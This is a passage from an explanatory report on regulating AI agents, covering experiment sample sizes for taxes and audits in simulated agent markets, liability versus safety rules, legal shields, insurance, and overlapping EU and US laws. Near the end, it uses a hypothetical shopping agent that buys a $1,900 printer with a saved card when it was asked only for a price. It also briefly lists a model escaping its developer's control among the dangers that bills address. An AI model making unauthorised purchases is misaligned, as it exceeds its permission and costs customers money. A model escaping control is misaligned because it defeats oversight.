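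The simulation should record actual harm directly, and in the same way for all four groups. If the researchers relied on what operators report or auditors find, the markets without audits would appear to have the least harm. Total harm is a better measure than average harm per deal, and tax revenue should not count as a loss. Given what happened at AITRAP, researchers should also check that the software matches the rules that agents read.

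### Why an interaction takes four times the sample

Let *N*, *T*, *A* and *B* be the average harm in markets with neither instrument, the tax, audits and both. The tax reduces harm by *N* − *T* without audits and by *A* − *B* with them. Its average effect, known as a main effect, is half the sum of the two:

Main effect of the tax = ½ × [(*N* − *T*) + (*A* − *B*)]

The interaction effect is the difference between them:

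Interaction = (*A* − *B*) − (*N* − *T*) = *T* + *A* − *N* − *B*

Suppose each group has *m* markets and harm varies between markets with a variance of σ². Each group's average then has a variance of σ²/*m*. When independent quantities are added or subtracted, their variances add up, so the interaction has a variance of 4σ²/*m*. The main effect combines the same four averages but then halves the result, which divides the variance by four:

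| Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|
| Main effect | ¼ × 4σ²/*m* = σ²/*m* |
| Interaction | 4σ²/*m* |

Variance shrinks in proportion to the number of markets, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many.

In practice the gap is usually wider, because interactions tend to be smaller than main effects. In the earlier example, harm is 100 with neither instrument, 80 with the tax, 90 with audits and 68 with both, so the main effect of the tax is 21 and the interaction is 2. If harm typically varies by 10 units between markets, 400 markets give a standard error of 1 for the main effect and 2 for the interaction. The tax clearly reduces harm, but we couldn't tell from the data whether the instruments are complements or partial substitutes. Detecting the interaction with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 3,100 markets.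 With 20 agents per market making 100 decisions each, a language model would have to make more than six million decisions.

By this standard, SWARM's five runs per setting are far too few. Toxicity in its strict market typically varied by about 0.01 between runs. If Aiersilan and Savitt had tested two instruments in all four on/off combinations, with five runs of each, the standard error of the interaction would have been about 0.01, assuming independent runs. Only an interaction above roughly 0.02 would have been distinguishable from noise, and that is most of the circuit breaker's entire effect of 0.027.

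Researchers can reduce the noise by giving all four groups the same customers, jobs and news at the same moments. If these shared conditions account for 90% of the variation between markets, the experiment needs only a tenth as many markets, or about 310. Language models can respond differently to identical conditions, so the reduction would probably be smaller for them than for scripted agents.

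The result would still apply only to one tax rate and one audit frequency. Simulated markets could test more conditions by varying tax rates, audit rates, fines and the ease of changing identity all at once. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) used this approach in a game for human players, varying 14 features, including group size, communication and the cost of punishment. It ran each combination only once, because testing many combinations reveals more about interactions than repeating a few, and then tested its conclusions in a second wave of experiments.

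## How do the laws that apply to AI agents overlap?

Researchers can assign taxes and audits to simulated markets at random, but legislatures add new laws on top of old ones. An operator whose agent makes a costly mistake may face a lawsuit, a privacy regulator and an AI safety rule at once, or find that no law quite covers the mistake. Most AI laws are too new for there to be evidence of how they interact, so the best guide is economic theory about two older tools, liability and safety rules.

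### Why use both liability and safety rules?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It resembles a tax on harm, but it comes due only after the harm has happened, and usually only if the victim sues. A safety rule applies beforehand, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

Suppose an operator owns $300,000 and its agent has a 10% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm. Safeguards costing $50,000 a year would cut that chance to 2% and prevent an average of $80,000 of harm a year. But the operator can't lose more than it owns, so the safeguards save it an average of only $24,000 a year, and it won't buy them unless a rule requires it to.

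Rules have a different weakness. A regulator can't see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard, which is too strict for safe firms and too lax for dangerous ones. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) combines this weakness with the one above. In the model, firms know their own risks, and liability gives the dangerous ones a reason to do more than the standard requires. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would if nobody could sue.

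In Shavell's example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. Adding liability changes the best standard as follows.

| Firm's assets | Chance that victims sue | Best standard | Firms for which the standard binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
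| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All |

In the last row, liability is redundant, because no firm expects damages large enough to make it do more than the rule requires. Liability probably also adds little when an operator hides behind disposable identities or costs thousands of customers a few dollars each.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give another reason to use both liability and safety regulation, which applies even to firms that can pay in full for the harm they cause. Under negligence, a common form of liability, a firm pays only if a court decides it took too little care, and the firm may not know in advance how much care the court will require.

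Suppose a firm can spend $20, $30 or $40 on care, which leaves average accident costs of $62, $40 or $35 respectively. Spending $30 is best for society because the combined cost of care and accidents is then lowest, at $70. The table shows the firm's own expected cost, including damages, with its cheapest choice in bold.

| What the court may demand (equally likely) | Spend $20 | Spend $30 | Spend $40 |
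|---|---|---|---|
| $25, $30 or $35 | $82 | $43 | **$40** |
| $5, $15 or $70 | **$41** | $43 | $52 |
| $15 or $70 | $51 | **$50** | $58 |

When the firm can predict the court fairly well, it spends slightly too much on care to make sure it avoids blame. It spends too little when it can't, because extra care then does little to protect it. The last row adds a rule requiring at least $10 of care and assumes that courts never demand less than the rule. Courts can then no longer set the standard at $5, so blame becomes more likely and the firm raises its spending to the best level, even though it was already spending more than $10.

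A rule helps only firms that would otherwise take too little care. Kolstad and colleagues show that when firms already spend too much on care, a rule makes the overspending worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed part of their argument, which needs a further mild assumption. Courts have decided few cases involving AI agents, and too little care seems the more likely problem there, but a firm that expects hostile juries could overspend instead.

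### When does a legal shield do harm?

Following a safety rule doesn't normally protect a firm from being sued. But some AI bills would give firms full or partial protection from legal claims if they pass an audit or meet some other condition.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage by showing that an approved private body had certified its model. The federal RISE Act, introduced the same year, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish certain technical documents. Texas's AI law, which has been in force since January 2026, is narrower and protects firms from state penalties for some violations that they discover through their own testing.

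Supporters of liability shields argue that firms need a reason to volunteer for audits. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who opt in to private certification be protected from claims over customers' misuse of their models. A shield can also correct the overspending that Kolstad and colleagues describe. In a model like theirs, if a certificate for $30 of care guaranteed safety from lawsuits, a firm would spend exactly $30, however unpredictable the courts were.

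That works if the certifier knows the right level of care for each firm. Shavell's example shows what can go wrong if it doesn't. His figures fit a formula in which a firm that spends *x* dollars on care has an accident with probability e^(−*x*/10). For firms with $80,000 of assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the formula gives these averages per firm.

| Law | Spending on care | Expected harm | Total |
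|---|---|---|---|
| $70 standard, victims can sue | $83 | $11 | $95 |
| $70 standard with a full shield | $70 | $50 | $120 |
| $86 standard with a full shield | $86 | $10 | $96 |

With a shield, every firm stops at the standard. At $70, expected harm more than quadruples because the dangerous firms no longer have a reason to exceed the standard. At $86, the shield does little damage. A shield is therefore dangerous when it takes a minimum standard that legislators wrote assuming victims could sue and turns it into a defence against those victims. It changes little where lawsuits were already too weak to affect anyone's behaviour.

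The example assumes that every certificate is honest. A shield makes certificates more valuable, which gives developers more reason to look for lenient auditors, just as legal recognition raised the value of a good credit rating. The Texas approach partly avoids this problem because it rewards a firm for finding faults rather than, as a certificate does, for finding none.

Legislators can also limit the legal protection that a certificate gives. They could have courts presume that a certified firm was careful but let victims prove otherwise, or they could protect the firm only against claims about dangers that the auditor tested for. A model that passes a test of whether it helps users make biological weapons may still spend customers' money without permission.

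EU law links rules and lawsuits in the opposite way. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage in question. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. An audit that uncovers a violation makes a lawsuit easier to win, so audits and liability should reinforce each other. But the presumption could also discourage firms from commissioning audits that the law doesn't require.

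### When does insurance make firms safer?

Insurance can connect audits with liability because an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to check how careful its customers are. If the law makes the operator with $300,000 insure the full $1 million, a fair premium would be $100,000 without the safeguards and $20,000 with them. The $80,000 discount exceeds their $50,000 cost, so the operator would install them.

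This depends on audits and a legal requirement to insure. Without an audit, the insurer can't tell who has the safeguards and must charge everyone the same, so the operator saves nothing by installing them. The operator also no longer has its own $300,000 at stake, so it may become more careless, a problem known as moral hazard. Without a legal requirement, the operator wouldn't buy full cover, because insurance and safeguards together cost $70,000, whereas having neither costs it an average of $30,000.

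Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gathers cases from other industries to work out when insurers reduce harm overall. Some have enforced private safety codes, audited customers and paid for safety research. Others have charged too little in order to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout's framework asks two questions:

- Would firms otherwise take too little care, for example because they can't pay for the harm, are racing competitors or are overconfident?
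- Can the insurer do something about it, given the kind of customer and risk, the kind of insurer and the structure of the insurance market?

Trout expects insurers to make the most difference to catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and much less to small losses and accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, because buyers can take their business elsewhere. For the largest AI developers, Trout recommends compulsory catastrophe cover from a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. The mandate should bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the firm they insure, because the firm would still bear the risk itself. A broad mandate for routine losses would do less good.

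Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which has an interest in such a mandate but did not fund the research. The recommendation also rests on theory and analogy, because insurers have little experience of AI catastrophes. Tomei and colleagues point out that many firms build on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims across several industries at once. This makes an insurer with 1,000 customers less diversified than it looks.

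A legal shield that stops victims of a certified agent from suing would weaken its insurer's influence, because the insurer would have fewer claims to pay and less reason to inspect the agent. Legislators who combine audits, insurance and a shield may therefore get less inspection than from audits and insurance alone.

### Overlapping duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act leaves existing law in place. An agent's handling of personal data must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An online platform where the agent trades may fall under the Digital Services Act, and anyone the agent's software injures can bring a claim under product liability law.

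The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. The EU's digital omnibus, a simplification package, postpones these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Until then, older laws provide most of the rules for agents used in these ways.

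Once the duties apply, some will repeat duties under the GDPR. A bank that uses an agent to assess loan applicants may have to study the agent's effects on their privacy under the GDPR and on their fundamental rights under the AI Act. The AI Act lets the bank reuse the privacy study and add only what is missing. It also requires authorities to take account of fines that others have already imposed for the same conduct, which makes firms less likely to pay twice for one mistake. In SWARM, the software charged both parties for all of the harm, so together the agents paid for it twice.

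Reports of failures are harder to combine. A firm generally has 72 hours to report a data breach under the GDPR, while the AI Act normally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident. A separate part of the simplification package the Commission proposed in November 2025 would create a single portal for several kinds of incident report and extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours. The portal would remove duplicate paperwork, but the same regulators would remain and would still have to agree on who acts first.

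The AI Act and the GDPR can conflict over how long to keep an agent's logs. Auditors need detailed logs, and the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep theirs for at least six months. The GDPR limits how long a firm may keep personal data, which an agent's logs may contain a lot of. Data protection law takes precedence where the two differ, so an operator can't keep all its logs indefinitely in case an auditor asks for them.

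The Digital Services Act requires larger marketplaces where consumers buy from businesses to collect each seller's name, contact details and proof of identity. Many of the other instruments depend on this information, which also makes it harder for a banned seller to return under a new name. But the duty doesn't cover a marketplace where businesses' agents trade only with one another, such as the one that sells supplier reports.

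### Federal floors and ceilings in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). One developer may therefore have to describe the same safety plan and report the same incident to three states. Congress could add a fourth set of duties by setting a minimum standard that states can exceed, or replace the other three by setting a maximum that they can't.

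A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling sets a maximum. Many proposals for a "uniform national standard" do both. Suppose three states require operators to have 0%, 5% and 20% of their agents' jobs audited, and Congress chooses 10%. A floor would raise the first two states to 10%, a ceiling would lower the third to 10%, and a law that set both would put all three at 10%.

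| State's own rule | Federal floor | Uniform standard | Ceiling with no federal audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| **Average, if the states are equal in size: 8.3%** | **13.3%** | **10%** | **0%** |

In this example, a uniform standard raises the average audit rate, although it halves the rate in the strictest state. If that state had 60% of the operators and the other two had 20% each, the average would be 13% without action by Congress, and the uniform standard would lower it. A ceiling with no rule of its own is worst for safety because it removes protection without replacing it.

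The case for a ceiling is that firms can follow one set of rules more cheaply than fifty. One state's stricter rules can also achieve little for the country as a whole, as in the simulation of nested car standards. But AI models differ from cars because a developer usually trains a single model for all states, so a strict California rule about training also protects people in Ohio. Rules about use are less likely to protect people in other states, because operators can more easily vary what an agent is allowed to do based on where the customer lives.

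During 2026, proposals in Congress moved from barring stricter state AI laws towards setting federal minimums that states could exceed. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft released in June, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for a period of three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, also contained language overriding state safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to that language in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

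By 4 December, Congress had three main proposals before it, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that none of the three would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would override some of those laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

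| Proposal | Who examines the models | Federal power over them | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Could block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Stay |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Must approve a model before release | Stay |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets standards and could block models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Stay |
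| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Could block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Some overridden |

Under Anthropic's draft, the danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. In that case, a new federal power could reduce oversight by narrowing an older one. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on, and said the company had been advocating them with federal and state lawmakers since June.

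The draft forbids paying evaluators based on their results. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this isn't enough if developers also choose their evaluators, because an evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even when the fee is fixed. The SAFE AI Act would avoid that conflict by using government staff, but the government would need enough skilled people to test every leading model.

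The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the four that Hashim and colleagues describe as combining inspections with a broad liability rule, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would begin 18 months later. Officials would therefore have this circuit breaker well before the inspections that could help them decide when to use it. Separately, a White House task force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and those audits may partly fill the gap.

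Even a clear federal ceiling leaves room for dispute about which state rules it covers. Suppose a state requires agents to ask before spending more than $100. The requirement looks like a rule about use if an operator can enforce it with a setting in its payment software. But if a developer has to train the model to ask, it looks like a rule about development, which the June draft would have overridden. That draft left most companies that merely use AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). A court that read "development" broadly could therefore remove a state's rule without a federal rule to replace it.

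### What happens after an unauthorised purchase?

Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to find the price of a $200 printer, and the agent uses a saved card to buy one for $1,900. The purchase injures no one, but the cost has to fall on someone.

| Law | Effect on this purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law | A consumer can usually cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days; a business customer can't | Protection for consumers, gap for firms |
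| EU payment law | The bank must refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise | May duplicate the right to cancel |
| GDPR | Applies to the personal data the agent used; the firm may have to report a breach if data reached the wrong seller | Separate duty, no refund in itself |
| EU AI Act | Ordinary shopping is not a high-risk use | Gap |
| EU product liability | Covers injury, damaged property and some lost data, but not a purely financial loss | Gap |
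| US state contract law | In nearly every state, software can make a binding contract without a person reviewing it | The sale may stand |
| US credit card law | Limits the customer's loss to $50 if the user of the card had no authority | Unclear for agents |
| State laws on advanced models | Aim mainly at catastrophic risks | Gap |
| SAFE AI Act, if passed | Developer liable for unintended actions against third parties | May not cover the agent's own customer |

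The main uncertainty is whether the customer authorised the payment, because they gave the agent access to the card but not permission for this purchase. If the bank treats access as permission, the customer loses the refund. If it doesn't, the bank may return the money while the customer still has the printer, and the seller, which did nothing wrong, may have to get the printer back. European consumers could have two ways to recover the same $1,900, while a European firm or an American customer might have none.

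The customer could in principle sue the operator, but few people would pay a lawyer to recover $1,900, and the operator's terms of service may limit what it owes. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists the chance that nobody will sue among the main reasons to prefer regulation to liability. If the agent makes the same mistake with 10,000 customers, the total loss is $19 million, but each customer still has little reason to sue. That total is also far below the $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's draft.

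A narrow rule could close most of this gap by requiring the operator to refund any purchase outside the customer's stated limits unless it had logged the customer's approval. The operator is best able to add a confirmation step, and under this rule it would pay for leaving one out. It would also have a reason to keep the log that a bank, court or auditor would need to settle the dispute. The rule would also have to cover business customers and require the return of the printer, so that nobody could claim the money twice.
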